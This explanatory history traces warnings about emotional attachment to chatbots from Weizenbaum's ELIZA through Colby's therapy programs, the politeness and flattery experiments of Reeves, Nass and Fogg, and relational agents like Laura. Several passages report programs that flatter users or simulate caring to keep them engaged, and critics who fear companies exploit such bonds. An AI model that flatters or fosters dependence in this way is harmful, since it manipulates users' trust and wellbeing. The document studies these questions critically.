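# Why early warnings about emotional attachment to chatbots went unheeded

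## What was warned about, by whom, and what heeding it would have meant

Emotional attachment to a chatbot is a felt bond with a conversational program. A person who has one seeks the program out, confides in it, and may grieve when it disappears. Psychologists use "attachment" in a stricter sense, and whether these bonds meet it is in dispute. Companies sell companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. These apps have made such bonds familiar, and some users of general assistants such as ChatGPT form them too.

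Worry about emotional attachment to chatbots is much older than chatbot products. It begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who in the mid-1960s wrote ELIZA, which most histories call the first chatbot. The way people treated it helped move him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Psychologists, philosophers and eventually some AI companies have since issued their own warnings. Not all of them warned of the same thing, and whether each warning was heeded depends on what it asked people to believe or do.

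### How ELIZA worked

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that ran on MIT's time-sharing system, which let several people use one large computer from remote typewriters. The user typed a sentence and the program typed one back. The program had 411 lines of code, according to Berry, Ciston and colleagues in *ELIZA: Rediscovering the First Chatbot*. A separate file, the script, determined what it could talk about, and the same program could run many scripts. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the doctor replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the doctor has some purpose in asking.

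A script consists mainly of keywords, each with a set of rules and, in some cases, a rank. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right and picks the keyword with the highest rank. A decomposition rule, a kind of template, then splits the sentence into numbered pieces, and a reassembly rule inserts some of those pieces into a stock phrase. Because Weizenbaum printed the whole DOCTOR script with his paper, a reader can work out by hand how the program replies to lines in his sample conversation, such as "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

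1. The program reaches the comma before it has found any keyword, so it deletes "Well".
2. It swaps the pronouns. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". "My" is also a keyword, of rank 2, and nothing else in the sentence outranks it.
3. The first template under "my" looks for "your" followed at some point by a word that the script tags as family, such as "mother". "Boyfriend" has no such tag, and the template fails.
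4. The next template needs only "your", with anything or nothing on either side. It fits. Piece 3 is everything after "your", that is, "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reassembly rule for this template is the word "your" plus piece 3. The typewriter prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

The program also saves replies for later, without showing the user. When "my" is the top keyword, it builds an extra reply from a special list called MEMORY and adds it to a queue. Much later, the user types only "Bullies", which has no entry in the script. Because there is no keyword, the program prints the oldest reply in the queue, a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come here. The question looks like it comes from a therapist who has been connecting the user's remarks throughout the conversation.

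The sympathy works the same way. The script lists four words, "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick", and when one of them follows "I am", a rule inserts it into the phrase "I am sorry to hear you are". The next time the template fits, the program uses the second phrase in its list, which asks whether coming here will help. In the sample conversation, the second phrase comes straight after the first.

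ELIZA's side of that conversation seems genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team restored the original program from Weizenbaum's archive and ran it with the 1966 script. The program reproduced the published dialogue except in two places. The user's side is less certain. Berry and Ciston (2024), who belong to a group that studies the ELIZA archive, found a March 1965 version in which the user hopes to get along with her father, rather than her mother as in the published text. They think Weizenbaum tidied the text and probably drew on several conversations.

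### What Weizenbaum saw

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types to them, not a companion or even a chatbot. His 1966 paper supports this, since it proposes experiments on what people believe about the machine. In one, the experimenter would let subjects believe they were typing to a person, then gradually make the script worse to see when they stopped believing it. In another, the experimenter would tell subjects that it was a machine and find out what they came to think about it. Weizenbaum had already found informally that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

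Weizenbaum thought ELIZA seemed to understand people mainly because of what they assumed about it. Speakers want to feel heard, so they credit the other party with knowledge and insight it has never shown, and they invent reasons for replies that make little sense. They stop believing only when these excuses become too many and too contradictory. The same discussion contains what is probably the earliest warning in this history. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA shows how easily a program can create the illusion of understanding, and hence perhaps of judgment that deserves to be believed, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there." He was thinking of the important decisions that people were beginning to base on computer output, not of love or loneliness.

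A year later, Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) told the story for which ELIZA is now best known. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period and knew it was a machine, asked one day if she might talk with it. After typing a few sentences while he watched, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum offered the story as testimony to the program's success. His one reservation was technical. The program kept up its illusion by hiding its misunderstandings, and a useful system would have to reveal them. Much of the paper concerns a more capable ELIZA that could do calculations and, with a script by another MIT researcher, quiz a student on how to synchronise two distant clocks. He even wrote that the programs "understood what they were being told".

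This is hard to reconcile with Korducki's (2025) claim in *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI* that Weizenbaum regretted his creation "almost immediately". His alarm seems to have come later. In his 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston compare with the earlier account, the secretary's request takes on a different meaning. Weizenbaum writes that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and that he had not realised such short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

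Later retellings, including Weizenbaum's own, have embellished the story. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he invites the secretary into his office and sits her down at the keyboard, whereas in his 1967 account she asked to use the program. An IEEE Spectrum headline says that people "demanded" privacy. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* adds users who sat at the terminal for hours, whom neither paper from the 1960s mentions. Many writers assume the secretary was the young woman with the boyfriend in the sample conversation. Berry and Ciston think this is a confusion, although one informant told them that the two were the same person. A play by Tom Holloway, which IBM Alumni Australia's *ELIZA* (2026) recommends, calls her Becky and has her confide in the machine as Weizenbaum's test subject.

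The anecdote is weak evidence that the woman had formed a bond with the program. The accounts of 1967 and 1976 do not record what she typed or how she felt about it. Her employer was watching her type to a make-believe psychiatrist, which was a good reason to want him out of the room, whatever she felt about the program. According to the 1967 paper, first-time users were also told to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of the confiding was role-play. The anecdote does show that she knew she was typing to a machine and still treated the exchange as private.

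Her request has nonetheless become the standard illustration of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words resemble those of a person who has them. Berry and Ciston quote two older definitions, one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and one by Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT. Both describe people mistakenly reading more understanding or intelligence into a program than it has. Smithsonian Magazine applies the term to the secretary, but by Weizenbaum's account she knew she was talking to a program. Emotional attachment and the ELIZA effect often occur together, but a person can be fond of a program while knowing what it is.

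That possibility undermined Weizenbaum's original remedy of explaining the program, because the secretary had watched him build it. His 1966 paper opens with the thought that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and he says he wrote the paper to do this for ELIZA.

### Four different claims

Later writers who cite Weizenbaum tend to treat four different claims as one. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and a reasonable person can accept one and reject the others.

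- The bonding claim: people will form emotional bonds even with simple programs, and even when they know that these are programs.
- The harm claim: such bonds leave people worse off, for instance through emotional dependence, a reliance on the program that they find hard to reduce and that interferes with the rest of their lives.
- The deception claim: to invite a bond by simulating feeling is to deceive someone, and this is wrong in itself.
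- The exploitation claim: whoever makes the program will use the bond for their own ends, such as selling more or holding people's attention.

A modest number of well-observed cases is enough to establish the bonding claim. Establishing the harm claim takes much more evidence, because researchers have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use the program. No study can refute the deception claim. If a lonely widower is happier for his evening conversations with a machine, the harm claim is false in his case, but his happiness does not affect the deception claim. The exploitation claim is a prediction about businesses, and it could be false even if everyone bonded with chatbots, if nobody found a way to profit from those bonds.

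Weizenbaum plainly made the bonding claim, in 1976, on the basis of what he had seen around him.

Weizenbaum was less clear about harm. "Delusional thinking" describes a fault in what people believe, and his remarks on DOCTOR do not describe anyone whose life went wrong because of it. He came closest in his account of the compulsive programmer. When kept from working on his program, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote, this man becomes "visibly depressed", sulks, loses interest in everything around him, and recovers only when he gets a new opportunity to compute. That is very close to what people now call emotional dependence, and in the 1976 book Weizenbaum himself connected programmers with DOCTOR's users, noting that programmers often form strong emotional ties to their computers after only short exposures. But the programmer is attached to the activity of programming, which involves no simulated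 listener. Figueroa-Torres (2024), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, presents Weizenbaum as a strong critic of "potential dependency" on conversational systems, which fits the programmers better than it fits DOCTOR's users.

He did make a version of the deception claim. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he objected to a program pretending sympathy when it was only following instructions, because the pretence turned an encounter that might have changed both parties into an alienating one. He also thought computers should not do certain tasks, however good the results. A computer might reach correct decisions in psychiatry or in court, he wrote in 1976, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". His own record complicates the deception claim a little. In a 1962 article on a board-game program, he proposed measuring the success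 of an "artificially intelligent" program by the share of observers it fooled, multiplied by the time they stayed fooled. He later said that this work had established his status as a "charlatan or con man", but added in his defence that he had always explained the trick.

The claim about exploitation came mostly from people other than Weizenbaum. Nobody sold ELIZA, and the US Department of Defense paid for the research. In 1972 Weizenbaum complained that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", but his complaint was about accountability rather than exploitation. The idea that a company might earn money by making its customers fond of a program made little sense before companies had such programs to sell.

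His chief fear, which was not among the four, was that people would come to think less of what a human being is. He argued in the 1976 book that computers had reinforced older pressures driving man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". He drew on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written of policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated". He had personal reasons to take the point seriously, having fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen. He later described those years as an introduction to the miscarriage of "the ultimate form of rationality". In this view, the people who confided in DOCTOR were a symptom of the mechanistic image, as were the psychiatrists, among them Kenneth Colby of Stanford, who hoped to automate therapy, and the people who thought that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. A University of St Andrews lecture slide,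 *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists these last two reactions among those that shocked him. A companion slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, notes that the book attacks only some uses of AI, not its possibility.

This affects what heeding Weizenbaum would have meant. A companion app with strict time limits and no dependent users would satisfy many of today's critics, but it would probably still have appalled him.

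### The warnings after 1976

Other people developed most of what he had not. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) made the deception claim against robot pets for old people. Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) was chiefly about harm and drew on years of fieldwork with children, old people and robots. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz's *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012) set out the exploitation claim. AI companies then began publishing warnings too, including *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and OpenAI's 2024 safety document, or "system card", for its model GPT-4o.

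Suchman and Turkle, who have both worked on this subject for decades, each published on it again in 2026. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) returns to an argument she first made in 1987, that people in conversation work out together what they mean, in open situations that no program can fully take in. Turkle has a new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, which James Gleick reviewed for the *New York Review of Books* alongside a history of ELIZA, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026).

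In the table the intended audience is mostly an inference from where each warning appeared.

| Year | Author | Claim | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Weizenbaum | Programs easily create an illusion of understanding, and people may trust their judgment because of it | Computer scientists |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum | People bond with programs they know to be programs; some human tasks should never go to computers | General readers and colleagues |
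| 2002 | Sparrow | Robot pets comfort old people by deluding them, and it is wrong to build them for that | Ethicists and designers |
| 2011 | Turkle | People who settle for simulated company come to expect less of one another | General readers |
| 2012 | Scheutz | One-sided bonds with robots leave people open to manipulation | Roboticists and ethicists |
| 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues | People who see a chatbot as human-like may trust it too much and confide too much | AI researchers and developers |
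| 2024 | OpenAI | Users may form social bonds with the model and feel less need of other people | Users and outside experts |
| 2026 | Suchman | Machines still cannot make meaning with people; attention belongs on those responsible for them | Scholars of technology |
| 2026 | Turkle | The intimacy that machines offer is artificial | General readers |

Between 1966 and the company documents, few of these authors wrote mainly for the people who build chatbots. The clear exception is Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, which appeared in a leading journal in his own field. Figueroa-Torres observes that social criticism of conversational systems has settled in separate university departments, with its own funding and career paths, and has little presence at the large technical conferences. A warning can therefore be well known in those departments without reaching the people who build the systems.

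### Four grades of response

"Unheeded" can mean anything from total silence to a polite reply and no change, so it helps to grade the responses.

- Noticed: the intended audience knows about the warning. Sales, reviews and citations are the usual signs.
- Answered: someone who could act on the warning, or who speaks for those who could, replies with reasons. A rebuttal counts.
- Studied: someone gathers evidence that could show the warning to be right or wrong.
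- Acted on: someone changes a product, a professional practice or a law, at least partly because of the warning.

The grades need not come in this order. A legislature can act on a risk that nobody has studied, and a company can study one for years without replying to the people who warned about it. A careful rebuttal is not neglect, even if it later proves mistaken. A firm that shortens its chatbot's conversations to save on computing costs has not heeded a warning, because it made the change for an unrelated reason.

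How to act on the warnings depends on the claim. Someone who accepts the bonding claim can at least build programs that make their limits obvious. Weizenbaum did this in 1967 with a script that asked questions where DOCTOR's replies would have concealed its lack of understanding. Acting on the harm claim would mean running long studies before a product reaches millions of people, and setting limits or offering help when users become dependent. To address the deception claim, a maker would have to stop its programs from professing feelings, even when users like it and do well. A notice that says "this is a machine" would hardly be enough, since Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that DOCTOR was a program. The exploitation claim would require companies to change how they earn their money, and in particular their habit of judging a product by engagement, meaning how much and how often people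 use it.

On this scale, Weizenbaum's book reached the first two grades quickly. AI researchers answered it in reviews the year it came out, and *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an article in the MIT student newspaper, called it "best-selling". Evidence that anyone studied the book or acted on it in those years is much harder to find, and some psychiatrists who had seen ELIZA drew the opposite lesson from the program.

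## How confiding in a machine came to be seen as a benefit

Weizenbaum met many such psychiatrists. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled that they kept telling him ELIZA was "great stuff" and urging him to develop it for psychiatry. He called them "instant converts". Like him, they had noticed that people would type private things to a program within minutes, but they saw this as the start of a treatment. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital with its own research on conversations between people and computers was more cautious about using ELIZA with patients. Weizenbaum said the group helped him guard against the enthusiasts.

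Kenneth Colby of Stanford did more with the idea than any other enthusiast. He had practised psychoanalysis for many years and written a respected primer for therapists. According to *Kenneth Mark Colby*, a University of California obituary by two colleagues, he became disenchanted with psychoanalysis because it produced no reliable data. He complained that nobody could tell fact from invention in a clinical report. A computer that conducts therapy leaves a complete transcript, which may have been part of the attraction.

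### Several hundred patients an hour

In February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA, Colby, Watt and Gilbert announced their own program in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. According to *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982), patients could type whatever they liked, and the program tried to reply as a therapist would, with questions, clarifications, rephrasings and occasional interpretations. Citing the 1966 paper, Selmi and colleagues add that almost everyone who used the program felt annoyed or frustrated because it often failed to answer pertinent questions.

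That is very different from Weizenbaum's stories of people who took to DOCTOR at once. Perhaps a program can easily get through a few minutes' demonstration, but someone who wants help soon asks it something it cannot answer.

Colby and his co-authors were nonetheless hopeful, writing that a time-shared computer could handle "several hundred patients an hour". eMHIC, a digital mental health network, still quotes the passage. They said the program needed more work before it was ready for patients, but that hospitals short of therapists could use it if it proved beneficial. They also said it would not replace the human therapist, who would help to design and run the system and so become "a much more efficient man". Weizenbaum reprinted the passage near the start of his 1976 book as an example of what had shocked him.

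McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, describes a 1965 demonstration at Stanford that closely resembles the story of Weizenbaum's secretary. The visitor, the eminent Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov, typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and the program replied, "Tell me about your family." Although he knew what a computer was, Yershov confided his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and others watched. Weizenbaum came to see delusion in such scenes, but McCorduck dates her lifelong interest in AI from this one. The museum that published her account introduces the exchange as a connection between two minds, "one human and one artificial".

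Reactions outside computing were mixed. Torrey (1969), in *This Date in UCSF History*, mentioned Colby's program alongside electric shocks to cure a husband of infidelity, and reported that Colby himself called the program "the mad doctor". The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of therapy terminals in cities, according to 99% Invisible, but nobody built it.

### The argument from scarcity

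Colby argued for an artificial therapist because human therapists were scarce. As McCorduck reports his reasoning, patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky. An artificial one would be there whenever they wanted it, and whatever its drawbacks, he thought it was better than what they had. When Weizenbaum said that human beings should be the ones to listen to other people's troubles, Colby replied that this was his point, because nobody was available to listen. In a 1967 paper that Selmi and colleagues cite, he answered the charge of dehumanisation by arguing that it was dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into hospitals, and that computers might help to undo that.

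This is a good argument, largely because it doesn't require the program to understand anything or match a human therapist. Colby could accept everything Weizenbaum said about illusion and still ask what help the patient would have until next month.

The "better than no help" argument assumes, however, that the program helps, which is far from obvious when it frustrates nearly everyone who uses it. It also assumes that the alternative is no help, but a hospital that could afford computer time in 1966 could have spent the money on nurses or group sessions. And the comparison holds only if the program does not affect the supply of human care. 99% Invisible raises this worry about present-day chatbots: if people accept them as a replacement for therapists, efforts to widen access to fuller care may stall, which would help maintain the shortage used to justify the chatbots. Finally, the argument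 covers only people who have nobody, not patients who already have a therapist or a friend who listens.

To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign patients like the ones Colby had in mind to either the program or whatever they would otherwise get, and look for harm as well as improvement. Sixteen years after Colby's paper, Selmi and colleagues could cite no such trial of his program. They planned one for their own program, MORTON, which gave a short course of cognitive-behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches depressed people to notice and correct distorted thoughts.

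*Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1990) reports a trial in which volunteers with depression had six therapy sessions with a computer, had the same kind of therapy from a person, or went on a waiting list. Both treated groups improved significantly more than the waiting group, and the advantage remained two months later. The trial found no difference between computer and therapist, but with just twelve patients in each group, it could have detected only a large one.

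A later trial, *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (2005), divided 45 outpatients in the same three ways, but the computer group also saw a therapist at every session, for 50 minutes at the first and 25 at the rest. Patients in both treatment groups again improved clearly more than those who waited. The computer group was scheduled for 250 minutes of a therapist's time per patient, compared with 450 for standard therapy. This supports Colby's more modest promise, that therapists could become more efficient, better than it supports his claim about patients who had no therapist. The trial excluded people with psychotic disorders or current suicidal thoughts, many of whom would have been in the state hospitals he was talking about.

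So Colby was right that a computer program can be better than waiting, at least for volunteers with mild to moderate depression. But the programs that produced this result gave patients little opportunity to confide. MORTON could interpret little free text and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Its messages used patients' first names and included "Good work!", but the program consisted of lessons with homework, and a patient could finish it without confiding anything. The trials measured depression and negative thinking, not whether anyone grew fond of the program or found it hard to give up, so they have almost no bearing on emotional attachment.

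Comparing a program of this kind with a self-help book would be more informative than comparing it with a waiting list. Selmi and colleagues mention one trial with phobic patients that compared a computer with both a human therapist and an instruction manual. Only preliminary results were available, and they favoured the computer. Colby would probably have accepted this design, since he called a good therapy program the "ultimate self-help book", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (2001).

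### From symptom to selling point

Supporters of computer therapy soon had a second argument, this one about confiding. Selmi and colleagues cite several studies in which patients willingly gave a computer sensitive information, and some preferred it to a clinician. MDedge, a medical publisher, also lists this as an advantage, since patients may disclose what they would be uncomfortable saying in person. This is plausible, and it is useful to a doctor trying to find out how much somebody drinks. But the same readiness to confide in a machine disturbed Weizenbaum, and the DeepMind researchers listed it as a risk in 2021 because people might confide too much. Whether it is good depends on what happens to the information and how the machine replies.

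Some retellings treat the secretary's request for privacy as evidence of a chatbot's appeal rather than as a warning. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), a study of why people talked to a Microsoft chatbot called Zo, uses her request to explain what made early virtual companions appealing. Brinkman and Grudin also cite a comparison in which 80% of exchanges with a chatbot named Cleverbot contained profanity, against 15% of instant-message exchanges between people. They take this loss of inhibition as consistent with evidence that chatbots can be effective non-judgmental counsellors, but the profanity could equally mean that people did not respect the chatbot.

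By 1982 the warning had acquired a label, "resistance", that made it easy to set aside. Selmi and colleagues cite Weizenbaum's book as an example of the resistance that computer treatment had met, and they describe resistance in general as an expected part of any change. They complain that such resisters often overlook understaffed hospitals. By the grades used in this report, this counts as an answer, but a thin one, because it explains why a person might object without addressing the objection.

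The argument from scarcity has lasted much better than Colby's program. John Greist, one of Selmi's co-authors, later told Psychiatric Times that his group's program for obsessive-compulsive disorder helped patients substantially less than the very best behaviour therapists did, but that fewer than 10% of people could get to those therapists. Alison Darcy's company Woebot Labs built its therapy chatbot to make up for a lack of affordable care, and 99% Invisible reports that the chatbot had 50,000 users within five days. Darcy's team noticed early on that people were forming emotional connections with it. Like Colby, she says that her program does not replace human therapists.

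### Credit and purpose

According to McCorduck, Colby and Weizenbaum first quarreled over credit. Weizenbaum charged that Colby's program was just a version of ELIZA. Colby replied that they had collaborated only briefly, that he had contributed the program's psychiatric skill himself, and that he was trying to make something practical while Weizenbaum had left his toy unimproved. The names probably made the quarrel worse, since McCorduck calls Colby's program Doctor and Weizenbaum called his therapist script DOCTOR. The line that got Yershov talking is also very close to one that DOCTOR types in the conversation Weizenbaum published, though any imitation therapist might ask about the family.

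Weizenbaum was also indebted to Colby, who was helping him before there was an ELIZA to copy. Shrager reprints the acknowledgements from Weizenbaum's 1963 paper on SLIP, the set of programming tools Weizenbaum later used to write ELIZA. In them, Weizenbaum thanks Colby for "continuing and generous advice and support" and explains that some features of SLIP came from trying to build something for behavioural scientists.

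McCorduck suggests that Weizenbaum "turned to moralizing" perhaps because nobody took up his complaint about credit. She is not a neutral witness, since she worked for a colleague of Colby's, agreed with Colby at the time, and later made an enemy of Weizenbaum with her own book. She also gets some details wrong. She calls SLIP a dialect of the programming language Lisp, but Shrager shows that Weizenbaum built it as an addition to Fortran. She may still be right about his motives, but pique would not make his objection wrong. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he feared computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, a worry that doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

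Colby and Weizenbaum never resolved their disagreement because they objected and argued on different grounds. Colby's argument was about the supply of therapy, and a successful trial would have strengthened it. Weizenbaum opposed machine therapy even if it relieved symptoms, so no such trial could have changed his mind.

### Overcoming Depression

Colby moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1974. In the 1980s, when ordinary people could afford computers, he and his son Peter, a programmer, wrote Overcoming Depression, and in 1989 they set up a company in Malibu to sell it. The program combined a written tutorial and cognitive therapy techniques with a dialogue in which the user could type freely. It sold for $200, and later for $99 as the Good Mood Program. The Los Angeles Times says that it sold thousands of copies and that its users included Veterans Affairs, the Navy and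 the health-care company Kaiser Permanente.

Colby had earlier spoken mainly of patients stranded in state hospitals. By now he spoke mainly of the roughly 90% of people with mental illness who, by his estimate, never sought professional help because of the cost or the stigma. For them, "no help" was a more realistic description of the alternative than it had been for hospital patients. But a hospital patient who did badly with the program would at least have had staff nearby, while someone using a $99 disk at home might have nobody.

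The program still conversed poorly. When Lawrence Magid, a newspaper columnist, tested it in 1990, he typed that he thought he would feel better if he were thin, and it asked, "Why are you thin?" He wrote that users who weren't crazy to begin with were likely to end up that way. Colby defended the program by saying that people enjoyed its errors. "Here you can laugh at its mistakes," he said, contrasting this with ordinary therapy, where the doctor is in control. This answers the charge of deception quite well, since people who laugh at a program's mistakes are not under much of an illusion, but it gives less support to the claim that the program treats depression.

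The evidence went against him on that claim. The 2005 trial report mentions a small controlled study in which the Colbys' program did not improve the results of treatment for depressed inpatients. These patients resembled the ones in Colby's original argument more closely than MORTON's volunteers did. But the inpatients were presumably receiving hospital care anyway, so the study tested whether the program added to treatment, not whether it was better than no treatment.

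Weizenbaum had persuaded few of the people building these programs. But a few thousand copies is a small market, and Selmi and colleagues had already observed in 1982 that widespread interest in conversational therapy programs "has not been evident". For decades, few people used machine therapists, mainly because the programs were not good enough.

### Politeness to computers

Two communication researchers at Stanford, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, gave designers another reason to welcome what had troubled Weizenbaum. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued that people treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places, without believing that the machines are alive. They took a finding from social psychology about how people behave towards each other, then repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

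One of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. If a teacher asks you how a lesson went, you will probably give a kinder answer than you would to somebody else. Reeves and Nass had participants take a short lesson from a computer, which then tested them and commented favourably on its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, some on the same machine and others on a second computer or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave it kinder ratings, yet participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

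The program in this experiment had no face and did not profess any feeling, so the result is hard to attribute to an illusion of sympathy. Reeves and Nass in effect agreed with Weizenbaum that "quite normal people" respond this way, but did not consider them deluded. They saw social responses as automatic habits that almost anything with a few social cues will trigger. This supports a weak form of the claim that people bond with machines, since someone can be polite to a machine for a few minutes without becoming attached enough to miss it.

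It also made the behaviour something to design for. Reeves and Nass advised Microsoft on Bob, a 1995 program in which cartoon characters guided people around their home computers. Bob failed, and the animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Office soon afterwards became notorious for irritating users, but the company kept developing human-like agents. Brinkman and Grudin place the paperclip at the start of the line of these agents that led to Zo.

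Nass and his student B. J. Fogg then tested flattery in a 1997 paper, *Silicon Sycophants*. Some participants knew that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still felt better and thought more highly of the computer than people who received neutral feedback did. Similarly, knowing how ELIZA worked had not put off Weizenbaum's secretary.

Reeves and Nass concluded from the politeness experiment that people are too kind to a computer that asks for opinions about itself, and that anyone evaluating software should therefore collect opinions some other way. Chatbot companies now routinely put the rating buttons directly under the chatbot's replies.

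### Programs built to keep a bond going

Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard of MIT went beyond brief courtesy to lasting relationships. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), they defined "relational agents" as programs designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. Their aim was to improve health. People who trust and like a therapist or coach tend to stay with a programme and benefit from it, and Bickmore and Picard wanted to know whether this would also be true with a computer.

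Their agent was Laura, an animated exercise adviser. In the trial, 101 people used an exercise system every day for a month. One group had a Laura that made small talk, expressed concern when they felt unwell, and referred back to earlier conversations. Another had a Laura that gave the same exercise advice but did none of this. After four weeks, people with the sociable version liked, respected and trusted it more, and were more eager to keep working with it.

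The trial did not show that these users exercised more. The bond was supposed to improve their health, but over one month the researchers could demonstrate only the bond. A month may be too short, but if users' wish to continue is the only thing that improves, researchers cannot tell a coach that helps people from a program that is merely pleasant to return to.

Bickmore and Picard were open about what they were doing. They called the agent's behaviour "simulated caring" in a related paper, *Towards Caring Machines* (2004), and closed the 2005 paper with a discussion of the ethics for designers. Picard had already devoted a chapter to possible misuses in *Affective Computing* (1997), the book that named the study of machines that recognise or express emotion. The design also included safeguards. Laura's users picked their replies from a menu, which kept the conversation close to what the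 designers had prepared, and the trial had a comparison group and a fixed end.

The ethical discussion stayed mostly among researchers, and the safeguards did not become standard outside research. Designers of chatbots that accept free text gave up the menus, and with them control over where a conversation could go. Bickmore went on to study what can happen without that control. In 2018 he and colleagues had volunteers ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant medical questions and say what they would do with the answers. Some of those actions could have caused serious harm or death, and the researchers warned patients not to rely on such assistants for medical advice.

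## How AI researchers answered Weizenbaum

The AI researchers who reviewed *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 said less than the psychiatrists did about people confiding in a machine. They argued with Weizenbaum about science, politics, the limits of computers and his treatment of colleagues. Two reviewers discussed his observation about DOCTOR's users, one in a sentence and the other in a paragraph.

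Three of these reviewers worked at Stanford. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", ran the university's AI laboratory. Joshua Lederberg was a geneticist with a Nobel Prize, and Bruce Buchanan was a computer scientist. Lederberg and Buchanan had helped create DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules from chemical data. A fourth reviewer, Benjamin Kuipers, was a doctoral student in AI at MIT, where Weizenbaum taught.

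### What the reviewers were answering

In April 1976 the trade magazine Computers and People reprinted the book's introduction. After the story of his secretary, Weizenbaum recalls once suggesting that he might rig the system to let him read all the conversations people had had with it overnight. People promptly accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He took this as "clear evidence" that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person.

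Users' wish to keep their ELIZA conversations private is not very clear evidence that they thought the program understood them. People also keep diaries private without imagining that the diary understands them. In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) objects that Weizenbaum never gave any proof of "powerful delusional thinking". Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise somewhat feigned, since he had built the program to imitate a therapist. He notes that, by Weizenbaum's own account, users knew a university professor had made ELIZA, which lent it the prestige of science. They may have trusted it partly because it came from MIT.

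Weizenbaum wrote only briefly about these users. A few paragraphs later he writes that people's emotional ties to machines should not be surprising in themselves, since any tool that someone uses skilfully becomes a kind of extension of the body. He was worried about a wider loss of human autonomy, and saw confiding in a computer as an extreme example of it. By the end of the introduction he has also brought in bureaucracy, the university and the Department of "Defense" (his quotation marks). He had first written a short article, hoping to deal with his misgivings there, but they kept growing. In the preface he warns that the book is "only nominally about computers".

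In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum joined a small, checkable observation about ELIZA to a large critique of science and the military. He did this deliberately, because he thought ELIZA was a symptom of a larger problem and wanted to discuss that problem. But readers who disliked the critique could dismiss the observation along with the rest of the book. Edmund Berkeley, the editor of *Computers and People*, recommended the book warmly but found many sweeping statements in it, some of them open to serious questioning, "starting with 'How do you know?'"

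### McCarthy and the "new left"

McCarthy's review angered Weizenbaum, who answered it charge by charge in a reply sent on 16 April 1976. By his account, McCarthy had traced the book's positions to a "new left" political ideology and had warned "the outside observer" that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum replied that "new left" was being used the way "pinko" and "commie" had been not long before, and he called the suggestion about MIT "bizarre and absurd".

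McCarthy found five main points in the book, which Weizenbaum restates in his reply:

1. Computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans.
2. There are tasks that computers should not do.
3. Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life.
4. Science is not the only source of knowledge, or even the main one.
5. Certain people and institutions are bad.

None of these is about what happened when people typed to DOCTOR. Weizenbaum accepted only the second as a main point. He wrote that he had never denied that computers could become very intelligent, and that he had said he saw no way to set a limit on their intelligence. He thought it would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not grow up as a person does.

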